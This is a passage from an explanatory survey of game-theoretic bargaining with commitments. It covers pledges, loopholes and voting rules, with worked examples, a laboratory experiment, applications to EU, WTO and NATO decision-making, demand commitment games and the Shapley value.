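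Suppose the parties demand 0.8 and 0.6, and both then learn that backing down costs 0.3. The party that demanded 0.8 would get 0.4 by conceding, or 0.1 after the cost, so it prefers conceding to deadlock. The party that demanded 0.6 would get only 0.2 by conceding, which is less than the cost, so it sticks to its demand and gets 0.6. If the cost is low enough, either party would prefer conceding to deadlock, but Dutta shows that the slight uncertainty about costs still makes the party with the clearly larger demand give way. If the cost is high enough, neither concedes.

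Each party therefore wants to make the smaller demand. This competition rules out disagreement in equilibrium when both parties face the same cost, and also when their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. Deadlock in the 2008 model thus depends on the assumption that a party's chance of being stuck is unrelated to how much either side demanded.

Conflict also disappears if both parties know from the start what backing down would cost each of them. In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, each party's cost rises with the size of its concession. The only equilibrium is efficient, and a party's share increases with its marginal cost of conceding.

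A simpler game in Dutta's 2012 thesis illustrates why. A party that accepts less than it demanded incurs a penalty of k times the difference. Suppose k is 1 for both parties. One demands 0.9, expecting the other to demand 0.1, but the other demands 0.5, so the demands exceed the surplus by 0.4. If the second party accepted the remaining 0.1, it would incur a penalty of 0.4, so it will certainly stick to its demand. The first party concedes, because it can accept 0.5, lose 0.4 to the penalty and still gain 0.1. Its high demand made the other party's refusal credible by leaving that party so little to accept. In equilibrium, the two demands add up to exactly 1, and neither party can get more than two thirds.

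A party with a higher k does better. If k is 3 for one party and 1 for the other, the first gets a share between 0.6 and 0.8. If the values are 30 and 10, it gets between about 0.73 and 0.76. As both costs rise in the same proportion, the range narrows toward 0.75, the share that matches the ratio of the costs. Two parties with almost unbreakable commitments can therefore still agree, as long as both know how costly each commitment would be to break. In a later model based on costly concessions, Dutta (2024) found immediate agreement when the parties avoid outcomes that both would want to renegotiate. Without that condition, equilibria with delay, in which demands change gradually, are also possible.

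### Pledges that lapse and pledges that last

In Miettinen and Perea's model, both parties can make new pledges before every alternating offer. They pledge simultaneously, as in the 2008 model, but no deadlock occurs. Both know who will make the next offer, so the proposer has no use for a pledge and the responder gets the larger Rubinstein share.

The responder does even better if the parties can pledge only in the first round and then play Rubinstein's game. With δ = 0.9, a proposer whose first offer fails becomes the responder and gets 0.474 one round later, which is worth 0.426 today. Miettinen and Perea show that the first responder can therefore pledge to refuse anything below the remaining 0.574. It can demand this much because the first proposer cannot pledge when its own turn to respond comes.

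When commitments last from round to round, conflict returns, but it delays agreement instead of ending the negotiation. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2014 model, the parties commit to offers that stay in force until the commitment decays at random, and a party whose commitment has decayed can make a new one. In the only stationary equilibrium, both parties start by committing to incompatible offers and agree when one of the commitments decays. The negotiation becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way.

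Suppose each commitment decays with probability 0.1 in every round, including the first, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The chance of agreement in any round is then 0.19, and the expected present value of the surplus is 0.19/(1 − 0.9 × 0.81), or about 0.70, so delay reduces its value by about 30%. The offers cannot be completely one-sided, because a party whose commitment has decayed could make a new one instead of accepting. Faster decay makes the final terms more equal. Parties that are more patient, more firmly committed or less averse to risk can expect a larger share.

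In Pei's model, the same two parties divide a new surplus in every period, as business partners might. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they agreed on. Pei assumes that each party values an extra unit less the more it already has, so equal shares give the largest total benefit. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, equal division gives a total value of 1.41, compared with 1 if one party gets everything.

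If past agreements had no effect on the status quo, pledges of half would fail for the same reason as in the 2008 model, because a party could save c by staying flexible. When each agreement sets a precedent, a flexible party that meets a pledge of everything gets nothing now and starts the next period with nothing as the status quo. A party that has spent c to pledge half also gets nothing now, but it protects the precedent, because the pledges conflict, no agreement takes place and the old status quo survives.

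Pei shows that there are equilibria in which both parties pledge half in almost every period, provided that they are patient and pledging reduces their payoffs only slightly. They occasionally stay flexible or pledge everything, because each party would stop pledging if it were sure that the other would never try to take more. Commitment is therefore compatible with fair division, though the result does not rule out worse equilibria.

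Other models explain tough bargaining without any actual pledge. In those that Roger Myerson introduced in 1991 and Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul developed in 2000, there is a small chance that a party is a stubborn type who will never accept less than a fixed share. An ordinary party can imitate that type, and the longer it holds out, the more likely it seems to be stubborn. If both parties do this, each waits for the other to give up, which delays agreement much as decaying commitments do. Unlike a committed party, an imitator could concede at any time, and its power comes entirely from the other side's doubt about whether it would. Dutta notes that Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found in 2002 that good alternatives to a deal may cancel the effect of the stubborn types.

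### Pledges in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested what people do when pledges are certain to hold. A proposer and a responder divided €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was €10. The 288 participants were students in Jena, Germany, with 96 in each of three treatments. Each participant kept the same role for 16 rounds and faced a new opponent each time.

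The first treatment was an ultimatum game in which the responder privately chose the lowest offer she would accept. In the second, the responder could first make a visible, irrevocable pledge to refuse anything below a stated amount. In the third, both parties made such pledges at the same time and saw each other's pledges before the proposer made an offer.

If people care only about their own money, the proposer should take everything in the ultimatum game. In the second treatment, the responder should pledge €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 they could get anyway. The third treatment has many equilibria, including one in which both pledge €6. But a proposer can do at least as well by waiting to see the responder's pledge, so Chlaß and Miettinen expected proposers not to pledge and responders to pledge €10, as in the second treatment.

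No responder pledged €10. The most common pledge was €6, half of the total, and the average was about €6.4, estimated by counting a pledge of €6 as anything from €6 to just under €7. Proposers in the ultimatum game were much bolder, although their position was almost a mirror image of the responder's in the second treatment. Seven of the 48 proposers asked for €10 or more, a total of 39 times, and proposers' demands grew as they gained experience.

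When both sides could pledge, proposers did so too, although they had no reason to. By the last rounds, nearly every pledge from either side was €5 or €6, and almost none conflicted. Equal pledges are not an equilibrium in the 2008 model, because pledging has a small cost there. In the experiment, pledging was free and pledges never failed, so it does not show whether people would avoid deadlock if each side could hope that the other's pledge would fail.

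Pledging helped responders, though by less than theory predicts. Over all 16 rounds, they earned about €1.24 more per round with pledges than without, and by the last round the gap was more than €2. They did not earn more than proposers in either treatment with pledges. When both could pledge, proposers still earned about €0.35 more on average.

Responders gained because pledges led to deals that would otherwise have failed. By the last round, proposers earned about as much in the two treatments with pledges as in the ultimatum game. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ultimatum game when only the responder could pledge, and 26 points more likely when both could. In the late rounds, participants in both treatments with pledges received nearly all the surplus. Theory predicts full efficiency in all three treatments, but the ultimatum game did not become more efficient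 with experience, because proposers kept making low offers that responders refused. A visible pledge showed the proposer which offers were certain to fail, whereas in the ultimatum game the proposer had to guess how little the responder would accept.

Participants may be less willing to commit fully when they can choose a weaker commitment. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both a minimum offer and the cost of accepting less. Many chose a cost too low to make the minimum fully credible, even though proposers conceded more to credible commitments.

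Chlaß and Miettinen considered four explanations for their results. A dislike of unequal payoffs explains why responders refused low offers, but not why they asked for so much less than proposers did in the mirror-image position. A model of noisy choice, in which people make a mistake less often the more they lose by it, fits the responders' pledges when only they could pledge. It does not fit the equal pledges in the third treatment, because proposers would have done better to wait.

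Two other explanations were more consistent with the data. The first is reciprocity. A responder who pledges €6 instead of €10 leaves the proposer a chance of a good payoff, and the proposer responds to this restraint with a fair offer. The second is a concern for equal opportunity, meaning that people care about how many real choices each side has as well as about the money. In the ultimatum game, the proposer can choose among many divisions, while the responder can only accept or refuse. The responder may therefore want a larger share as compensation and reject offers that fall short. A moderate pledge reduces this inequality by limiting the proposer's choices without removing them all. After the bargaining, the participants took a test of moral reasoning. Those who tended to argue in terms of a social contract and equal rights were also more likely to bargain as the equal-opportunity explanation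 predicts.

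## Commitments before a group vote

When two parties make conflicting pledges, neither can find another partner, so both have to wait or give up. In a larger group, the effect of conflicting pledges depends on the voting rule. Under unanimity, a deal has to satisfy every pledge that holds. Under any other rule, a proposer can win without the members who ask for too much. Miettinen and Vanberg built their model to compare unanimity with these other rules.

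### What happens in a round

The parties divide a surplus of 1 over as many rounds as they need. Each round runs as follows.

1. All n parties pledge at the same time. Each names the smallest share it will accept. A party that names less than its continuation value has in effect made no pledge, since it would refuse such a share anyway.
2. Chance decides which pledges hold. Each holds with probability ρ, whatever its size and whatever happens to the others. A party whose pledge fails has a loophole and may accept anything.
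3. Everyone learns which pledges hold. Chance then picks one party, each with probability 1/n, to propose a division.
4. The parties vote. A party whose pledge holds has to reject any division that gives it less, including one it would like to propose itself. If at least q parties vote yes, counting the proposer, the game ends.
5. If the proposal fails, all the pledges lapse and a new round begins.

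Miettinen and Vanberg illustrate a loophole with climate talks. A government has publicly insisted that each country's effort should be proportional to its emissions per head. Before the talks open, new data show that its emissions per head are higher than anyone thought. By its own argument, it should now contribute more, so it can give ground without embarrassment.

Pledges last for only one round because the model would otherwise be too complicated to solve. If they lasted longer, each party's strategy would have to cover every combination of pledges still in force, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parties. Miettinen and Vanberg also consider only stationary equilibria.

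### Three parties who must all agree

Suppose three parties need a unanimous vote, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. In one equilibrium, each party pledges to take everything except the continuation values of the other two. Each is betting that its own pledge will hold and the other two pledges will fail.

| Pledges that hold | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | The proposer gets about 0.455 and the others 0.273 each |
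| One | 0.375 | The party whose pledge holds gets 0.455 and the others 0.273 each |
| Two | 0.375 | No deal in this round |
| Three | 0.125 | No deal in this round |

The shares in the table follow from a 0.5 chance of agreement in every round. Let S be the expected surplus at the start of a round, discounted for delay. With probability 0.5 the parties divide 1 now, and with probability 0.5 they start again a round later, so S = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × S. That gives S = 0.909, and each party expects a third of it, about 0.303. The continuation value is 0.9 × 0.303, or 0.273, and the pledge is 1 − 2 × 0.273, or about 0.455. Two such pledges leave only 0.09 for the third party, which would rather wait for an expected 0.273.

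No party can do better by changing its pledge. A pledge affects the outcome only when it holds. When a party's pledge of 0.455 holds, the party gets 0.455 if both other pledges fail, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it waits, which is worth 0.273, so it gets about 0.318 on average.

If a party pledges 0.50 instead of 0.455, it leaves 0.50 for the other two parties, who need 0.545 between them, so there is never a deal and it gets 0.273. If it pledges 0.40, it still leaves too little when a second party's pledge of 0.455 holds. It therefore makes a deal in the same cases as it would with a pledge of 0.455, and it gets less whenever another party is the proposer.

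To reach a deal alongside another party's pledge, a party would have to lower its own to 1 − 0.455 − 0.273 = 0.273, which is no more than it could get by waiting. A party that lowers its pledge this far, or makes none, gets 0.455 only if it is the proposer and both other pledges fail. Its average payoff is about 0.288, compared with 0.318 from the aggressive pledge.

The same reasoning works for any number of parties and any values of ρ and δ. One party acting alone can make agreement more likely only by giving up everything above its continuation value. An equilibrium with delay therefore always exists under unanimity.

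The share of the surplus lost to delay varies a great deal. If ρ rises to 0.9, each of the three parties pledges about 0.87, and a round ends in agreement less than 3% of the time. Delay then wastes more than three quarters of the surplus. The final division is also very unequal, with one party getting 0.87 and the others less than 0.07 each.

### When equal pledges are stable

Under unanimity there may also be an efficient equilibrium in which each of the three parties pledges a third. The pledges add up to 1, so the parties agree in the first round even if every pledge holds. This is an equilibrium only if no party would gain by asking for more.

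With δ = 0.9, each party's continuation value is now 0.30. When a responder's pledge of 0.333 fails, the proposer offers that responder 0.30 and keeps the remaining 0.033. Another party could try to get that 0.033 by pledging 0.367 instead of 0.333. Suppose its pledge holds.

- If both other pledges hold as well, which has probability ρ², there is no deal. The party gets 0.30 by waiting and so loses 0.033.
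- If at least one other pledge fails and someone else is the proposer, the party gains 0.033. This has probability (1 − ρ²) × 2/3.
- If at least one other pledge fails and the party is itself the proposer, it would have received the extra 0.033 anyway.

At ρ = 0.5, the higher pledge has a 0.5 chance of a gain and a 0.25 chance of a loss, so it is worth making and the equal division is not stable. The equal division is stable only if the chance of a loss is at least as large as the chance of a gain, which requires ρ² to be at least 2/5, or ρ to be at least about 0.63.

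For n parties, a slightly higher pledge causes a loss when all the other n − 1 pledges hold. The condition for an efficient equilibrium is therefore

ρⁿ⁻¹ ≥ (1 − ρⁿ⁻¹) × (n − 1)/n, or ρ ≥ ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)).

The discount factor does not appear in this condition because it affects the possible gain and the possible loss equally. Miettinen and Vanberg also check larger demands, such as a pledge big enough to capture what two failed pledges would free. With three parties, this demand benefits the party making it only if ρ is below about 0.35. They prove that if the smallest increase in a demand does not benefit the party, no larger increase does.

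Unequal pledges do not prevent delay either. In any set of pledges that adds up to 1, some party has the smallest gap between its pledge and its continuation value. If that party raises its pledge by the size of the gap, any other party's loophole will free enough to cover the increase. The party raising its pledge faces the same odds as in the equal case, so below the threshold every stationary equilibrium involves delay.

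The table gives the threshold for groups of different sizes. Its last two columns describe the most aggressive equilibrium when ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9.

| Number of parties | Lowest ρ at which immediate agreement is an equilibrium | Chance of agreement per round in the aggressive equilibrium | Share of the surplus left after delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 75% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 50% | 91% |
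| 5 | 0.82 | 19% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1% | 10% |

With 27 parties, the number of EU member states, the threshold is about 0.97. The threshold rises with group size because a party that has asked for too much benefits if even one other pledge fails. In a group of ten with ρ at 0.9, at least one of the other nine pledges fails in about 61% of rounds.

Firmer pledges therefore make an efficient agreement possible, because they make gambling less attractive. They do not guarantee it, since the aggressive equilibrium exists at every ρ. With ρ at 0.9, three parties might each get a third immediately, or each have an expected payoff of about 0.075, depending on how they expect the others to act. The model does not determine which will happen.

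Equilibria can also exist between these extremes. Miettinen and Vanberg analysed them in the 2023 version of the paper, in which a party that becomes the proposer is released from its own pledge. With ten parties, ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, a deal in the least wasteful equilibrium with equal pledges requires at least five of the nine responders' pledges to fail in the same round. This happens about 2% of the time, and delay uses up about five sixths of the surplus. They also show that the shortest possible delay in such equilibria increases with the number of parties. Adding parties makes any given number of failed pledges more likely, but it also makes demanding more attractive.

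### One vote short of unanimity

Under any rule that requires fewer than n votes, the model has essentially one stationary equilibrium. Nobody pledges more than their continuation value, and the first proposal passes. For every value of ρ, the shares are the same as in Baron and Ferejohn's model, which has no pledges.

In the three-party example with δ at 0.9, if two votes are enough, the proposer needs only one of the other two parties. If all three still pledge 0.455, the proposer can choose either one when every pledge holds. If one of them had pledged 0.45, the proposer would always choose that party, which would give up 0.005 but no longer risk getting nothing. The other party has the same reason to pledge slightly less, and so on. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the model in which two shops selling the same product keep undercutting each other's price. It stops when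 pledges reach the continuation value of 0.30, below which a party would rather wait.

If no party pledges more than 0.30, no party wants to be the first to do so. A party that pledges 0.35 gets nothing when its pledge holds and someone else proposes, because the proposer gives 0.30 to the third party. Without the pledge, the party would have had an even chance of getting that 0.30.

This argument holds even if only one party is dispensable. With five parties and a quota of four, the proposer needs three of the four responders. If their pledges are equal, each responder has a one-in-four chance of being left out and can remove that risk by asking for slightly less. In equilibrium, the proposer gives three responders 0.18 each, keeps 0.46 and gives the fourth nothing. Every party is equally likely to be left out, and each expects 0.20 before the round starts. In the aggressive equilibrium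 under unanimity, with ρ at 0.5, each would expect only 0.14. All five therefore do better on average with the quota of four, even though any of them may get nothing.

The proof rules out the possibility that a few members hold out in every round while the others make deals without them. A member who is always left out has a low expected payoff, and therefore a low continuation value. It would do better to set its pledge slightly above this value, since it would then be one of the members that proposers could include for the smallest share.

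Miettinen and Vanberg mention some laboratory support for one part of this mechanism. In a 2018 experiment by Miller, Montero and Vanberg, proposers tended to leave out members who required a larger share to agree. The experiment did not test whether members foresee this and lower their pledges in response, which the argument also requires. The sudden change between unanimity and all-but-one voting also depends on members being able to undercut each other by tiny amounts. In a group of 27 with a quota of 26, a responder whose pledge equals everyone else's has only a 1 in 26 chance of being left out. A government might accept that risk if its position rests on a principle, which, as Schelling noted, is hard to adjust in small steps.

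Majority rule also seems to reduce delay when the parties cannot bind themselves but might be stubborn by nature. The two-party models of this kind, by Myerson and by Abreu and Gul, are hard to extend to larger groups because each party would need a belief about how stubborn each of the others is, and would have to revise all these beliefs after every offer and vote. In *Efficiency and surplus distribution in majoritarian reputational bargaining*, Ma (2023) analyzes three parties under majority rule and finds an equilibrium with an efficient outcome. A party's payoff in that equilibrium does not simply rise or fall with the probability that parties are stubborn.

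The more efficient voting rule may not be the more equal one. In the three-party example, majority rule gives the proposer 0.70, one responder 0.30 and the other nothing. In the efficient equilibrium under unanimity, each party gets between 0.30 and 0.40. If ρ is above 0.63, unanimity is as efficient as majority rule and much more equal, provided the three parties can coordinate on the efficient equilibrium. With more parties, the required ρ soon becomes very high.

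### Meeting more often

Holding rounds more often may also help, even under the unanimity rule, because a pledge is less likely to fail before the next vote. If loopholes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year and rounds are t years apart, a pledge holds until the next vote with probability e^(−λt), which approaches 1 as rounds get closer together. When this probability is above the threshold in the table, immediate agreement is an equilibrium again.

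If each party's loopholes arrive once a year on average, three parties would have to meet at least every five and a half months, ten parties about once a month, and 27 parties every ten days. Miettinen and Vanberg note that EU leaders hold a regular summit twice a year and that the general meeting on the UN climate convention takes place once a year.

Frequent rounds do not remove the bad equilibria. In the most aggressive one, a deal requires all but one of the pledges to fail in the same round. As the rounds get shorter, this almost never happens, and the expected payoffs fall to zero. In another equilibrium, a deal requires only one pledge to fail. As rounds become very frequent, the parties' combined expected payoff approaches λn/(r + λn) of the surplus, where n is the number of parties, λ is the yearly rate at which each pledge fails, and r is the yearly discount rate. With three parties,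 λ = 1 and r = 3%, delay loses only about 1% of the surplus.

When rounds are very frequent, the parties could have chosen an equilibrium without delay, so any delay is a coordination failure. When rounds are infrequent and ρ is low, such an equilibrium may not exist. This part of the analysis assumes that parties can make new pledges before every round, however soon it comes, which Miettinen and Vanberg concede may be unrealistic. A government that has to win over public opinion at home could not do so every ten days.

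### The EU, the WTO and NATO

Miettinen and Vanberg apply their results to international organisations that need every member's consent for important decisions, such as EU decisions on tax and foreign policy. In 2019 the European Commission complained that the unanimity rule had blocked key tax and growth proposals for years. The World Trade Organization missed a December 2002 deadline for changing its intellectual-property rules because a single member withheld its consent. When Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, the Turkish president repeatedly objected in public, which expert observers saw as an attempt to win concessions from the United States and other members. Miettinen and Vanberg see similar tactics in Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán's dealings with the EU and NATO.

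They emphasise that deadlock followed enlargement. The WTO's Doha round of trade talks failed after the organisation had grown in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and EU decisions in sensitive areas stalled after the 2004 enlargement. This fits a model in which delay gets worse as the group grows, but it is weak evidence that pledges caused the delay. Larger groups also have more varied interests and know less about each other's limits, and either could slow them down. The NATO case looks more like Schelling's house sale than like the aggressive equilibrium, in which every party pledges and hopes the others' pledges will fail.

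If the model is right, even a small reform could have a large effect. The EU already takes many decisions by qualified majority, which for most proposals means 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. Koenig's 2020 survey of diplomatic sources found that only six member states supported using this rule more widely. Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that governments might accept an all-but-one rule more readily, since it would only stop a single member from blocking the rest.

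Their main caveat is that an outvoted member in the model can at worst get nothing, whereas a real majority can adopt a policy that leaves the minority worse off than before. If a measure gives two members 0.5 each and leaves the third 1.5 worse off, a majority of two would pass it, although the group as a whole loses 0.5. Unanimity would block it. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this trade-off in the 1960s. As the quota rises, an outvoted member is less likely to be harmed, but reaching a decision takes more time and effort. Miettinen and Vanberg's model leaves out the harm to outvoted members.

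The model also assumes that waiting is always wasteful. If the surplus changes over time, waiting may be worthwhile, and majority rule can then lead to hasty agreements because a proposer who needs only a few votes may ignore what the other members would gain from waiting. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov and colleagues tested this with committees dividing a surplus of uncertain size. Unanimous committees were at least as efficient as majority committees, and much more efficient when an early agreement was a costly mistake. They rarely delayed without good reason. However, participants could not make binding pledges, so the experiment does not test the danger that Miettinen and Vanberg describe.

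### Pledging in turn

In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, all the parties pledge simultaneously. Hang and Wen (2026), in *On unanimity bargaining with commitment*, change only the timing. The parties pledge in random order, and each sees whether the earlier pledges held before choosing its own. Under unanimity, this game has a single stationary equilibrium, in which the parties agree immediately.

In the example with three parties, ρ at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, each party expects a third at the start of a round because there is no delay, so its continuation value is 0.30. The first party pledges 0.40, which is what remains after the other two continuation values. If this pledge holds, the others do not pledge more than 0.30, because they can see that doing so would only block the deal. If it fails, the second party can try for 0.40, and then the third. If all three fail, the proposer gets the 0.40.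 The first party whose pledge holds is thus in the same position as a proposer in a game without pledges. This result also applies when the parties differ in patience, in their power to commit or in their chance of becoming the proposer.

Hang and Wen conclude that the timing of the pledges causes the delay, not the unanimity rule itself. Miettinen and Vanberg had considered the same possibility in a footnote and reached a different answer. They wrote that when three parties pledge in sequence, an efficient equilibrium exists only if ρ is large enough. The 2023 version of their paper puts the threshold at about 0.47, only slightly below the 0.5 for simultaneous pledges under the same rules.

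The difference can be due to what later parties know when they pledge. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, everyone pledges before chance determines which pledges hold. If the parties pledge in turn, the last one knows how much the others have pledged but not whether those pledges will hold. In Hang and Wen's game, the last party knows both.

Suppose the first party has pledged 0.40, the second has made no pledge, and the third does not know whether the first party's pledge will hold. If the third party makes no pledge, it gets 0.40 only when the first party's pledge fails and the third party becomes the proposer, which has probability 1/6. If it also pledges 0.40, the probability rises to 1/3, because it now gets 0.40 whenever its own pledge holds and the first party's fails. Pledging does not lower its expected payoff when the first party's pledge holds, because it can then expect 0.30 whether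 it accepts a deal or waits. So it also pledges 0.40, and a quarter of the time both pledges hold and there is no deal. The third party still has an incentive to pledge at any ρ below 1.

The earlier parties can prevent this only by leaving the last party with something to lose. At ρ = 0.5, they could pledge 0.325 each, leaving 0.35. The last party's possible loss from asking for more would then just offset its possible gain. The lower ρ is, the more the earlier parties have to leave, until at least one of them prefers to gamble as well. That is why the sequential version in the footnote still needs a high ρ.

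Chung and Wood (2019), in *Threats and promises in bargaining*, found a similar effect with two parties. When the parties commit in turn, the first can make a moderate threat that persuades the second not to respond with its own. Sometimes the first party must also promise to accept the offer it asked for. These tactics do not work if both parties commit at the same time.

Hang and Wen's result therefore depends on a demanding condition, that each party learns whether a pledge is firm before making its own. An organisation could try to arrange this, for example by having governments announce their positions in turn and asking each one's parliament to confirm its position before the next government speaks. Without such a procedure, a government can announce a red line whenever it likes, and the others may not learn whether it will hold until shortly before the final vote.

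## Binding demands and partial agreements made in turn

Hang and Wen found a single stationary equilibrium. But if strategies may depend on the history of play, Ray's construction shows that three patient parties who must all agree can settle on almost any division, even when nobody can make a pledge. Some economists have dealt with this by making commitment part of the bargaining procedure. In one approach, a party that accepts an offer leaves with a binding share while the others keep bargaining. In another, each party in turn names a share it cannot later change.

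### Why three parties can agree on almost anything

The economist Avner Shaked found the problem in an extension of Rubinstein's game, and John Sutton and Maria Herrero reported his argument in the 1980s. Three parties, A, B and C, take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1, and all three must agree to a deal. The discount factor δ is 0.9.

Suppose everyone expects A to open by offering the whole surplus to B. If A instead proposes 0.2 for itself, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, everyone then expects C to get the whole surplus in the next round. That is worth 0.9 to C today, so C refuses. B makes the next proposal and offers C everything, because any other proposal would give either A or C at most half, and that party would refuse because it would expect everything a round later. So A gains nothing by departing from the expected division. A party that refuses the expected division gains nothing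 either, since the next proposer will offer the same division again.

Any other division can be an equilibrium in the same way, provided that δ is at least one half. An unexpected proposal leaves at most 1 for the two responders together, so one of them gets no more than half and prefers to wait for something worth δ. In a two-party game, a proposer can always win over the only responder by offering slightly more than δ, the most that waiting could bring. With three parties, the proposer would have to offer that much to both responders, and the surplus isn't large enough. For n parties the threshold falls to 1/(n − 1), so multiple equilibria arise more easily as the group grows. In *Multilateral bargaining with concession costs*, Caruana, Einav and Quint (2005) trace this multiplicity to each party's power to veto what the others have agreed.

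### Leaving with a binding share

Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, restored a unique outcome by letting a party that accepts its share leave with it, even if others refuse. The proposer then goes on bargaining over what is left with those who refused, and the share already taken is binding on everyone who stays.

Suppose A keeps x and offers y to each of the other two. If B accepts and leaves while C refuses, A and C have x + y to divide. They now play Rubinstein's two-party game, with C making the first offer, so C gets (x + y)/(1 + δ) one round later. C therefore accepts today if y is at least δ(x + y)/(1 + δ), which simplifies to y ≥ δx. A offers exactly δx to each responder, so x + 2δx = 1. With n parties, the proposer keeps

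1/(1 + (n − 1)δ)

and each of the others gets δ times as much. For three parties with δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.357 and the others 0.321 each.

The earlier threats no longer work. When A proposed 0.2 for itself, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, C refused because it expected to get everything in the next round. If B can leave with 0.6, A and C have 0.4 left to divide, and the two-party game has only one outcome. If C refused, it would get 0.21 a round later, worth 0.19 today, so it accepts 0.2. A complete proof also has to rule out equilibria in which B and C both refuse.

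Other procedures that break the negotiation into pairs give similar results. In *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, two parties bargain as in Rubinstein's game until one leaves with an agreed share and the other moves on to the next session. The equilibrium is again unique, and as δ approaches 1, its outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains.

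An exit rule makes sense only if the parties can settle one share before the others. An owner who takes cash for a plot of land can leave, but Caruana and colleagues point out that no party in a legislature can secure its funding until the whole budget passes. The rule's effect also depends on what the parties can see. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, found that several equilibrium outcomes are again possible when each responder learns only its own share. A responder who gets a surprising offer has to guess what the others were offered, and different guesses can support different outcomes.

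### Naming a price in turn

A proposal in these games sets out everyone's share, whereas in a demand commitment game a party names only its own. With two parties the difference doesn't matter, because a demand for 0.6 is also an offer of 0.4 to the other party. With three or more, a demand for 0.6 leaves open who will get the remaining 0.4.

Bennett and van Damme (1990), in *Demand commitment bargaining*, analysed a procedure that the game theorist Reinhard Selten had suggested. A randomly chosen party moves first, announces a demand that it cannot change and chooses who moves next. Each later party also announces a demand, and may then form a coalition with parties that have already moved if the coalition can win and its members' demands total no more than the surplus. The members get what they demanded and everyone else gets nothing. If the last party to move doesn't form a coalition, nobody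 gets anything.

Suppose any two of three parties can divide a surplus of 1, and the three move in the order A, B, C. Backward induction starts with C, which joins whichever of the others demanded less and keeps the rest.

B anticipates C's choice when it responds to A. If A has demanded 0.6, B can join A and get 0.4, or it can demand 0.59 and wait for C, which will join B because that leaves C with 0.41 instead of 0.40. B does better by undercutting A whenever A demands more than half. A would then get nothing, so it demands exactly half. B accepts the other half before C moves, so C is excluded.

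If A demands exactly half, B does equally well by accepting or by matching A's demand and waiting for C. Bennett and van Damme show that B must accept in equilibrium, because otherwise A would want to make the largest demand below half, and no such demand exists.

Moving first guarantees a party a place in the winning coalition, but not a larger share than its partner. Before chance picks an order, each party can expect a third. Once A is chosen to go first, it is sure of half. In Baron and Ferejohn's model without discounting, a proposer would keep two thirds. A partner who refuses in that model returns to a new random draw, worth a third on average, while a partner in the demand game can take the first mover's place by asking for less.

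A limits its demand because others can undercut it, just as undercutting limits pledges before a majority vote. If all three parties had to agree, A would demand the whole surplus, as in the ultimatum game.

### Unequal parties

Bennett and van Damme's main subject was the apex game, in which one large party can win with any small party. Without it, the small parties can win only if they all join together. With four small parties, a large party that moves first demands 0.75 and a small party accepts 0.25. The large party can't get more, because the four small parties could form their own coalition and get 0.25 each.

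If a small party moves first, there are many equilibria, and in some of them that party takes the whole surplus. If it demands everything, the other small parties get nothing by joining it. They may also get nothing by turning to the large party, which can exploit their weak position and demand everything too. They then lose nothing by agreeing to the first party's demand.

Bennett and van Damme doubted that sensible parties would behave this way. An indifferent party could threaten in advance to side with the large party unless the first mover demanded less. It would lose nothing by following through, and it would gain if the first mover believed the threat. When Bennett and van Damme excluded equilibria open to such threats, the only remaining shares were 0.75 for the large party and 0.25 for each small party in the winning coalition.

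Massimo Morelli applied sequential demands to government formation in *Demand Competition and Policy Compromise in Legislative Bargaining* (1999). The first party to move chooses the order in which the others move, and each party demands a share of the benefits of office and a policy. Morelli concluded that the parties in the winning coalition always divide the benefits in proportion to their bargaining power, whatever the order.

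Montero and Vidal-Puga (2007), in *Demand Commitment in Legislative Bargaining*, found a counterexample. Five parties have 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a majority needs 5. In a coalition of the largest party and a two-vote party, proportional shares would be 0.6 and 0.4. But suppose the largest party moves first and chooses the two one-vote parties to move next, leaving the two-vote parties until last.

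The largest party demands 0.98. The first small party asks for 0.01, which leaves 0.01 for the second, and the three of them have the 5 votes they need. If the first small party asked for 0.015 instead, the second could ask for slightly less than that and wait for the two-vote parties, which need exactly one small partner and would choose the one asking for less. So the first small party doesn't risk it. The same reasoning applies to a demand of 0.99 or 0.999, and in equilibrium the largest party gets the whole surplus. Montero and Vidal-Puga show that any of the five parties can do the same if it moves first and picks the right order.

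The small parties could do better by forming a different coalition, but the order of moves prevents them from coordinating. Proportional shares hold in some important cases, such as when all parties are equal or the game is an apex game. They also hold in this five-party example if the parties must speak in order of size.

### Prices and the Shapley value

When a partial coalition can earn something, a party's bargaining power depends on how much the others could earn without it. Suppose A, B and C can earn 100 together. A and B alone could earn 40, A and C could earn 20, and B and C could earn 10. A single party earns nothing.

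In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the 100 that is now called the Shapley value. In this method, the parties join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount its arrival adds to the total. A party's Shapley value is the average of its credits over all possible orders of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 40 | 60 |
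| A, C, B | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **35** | **25** |

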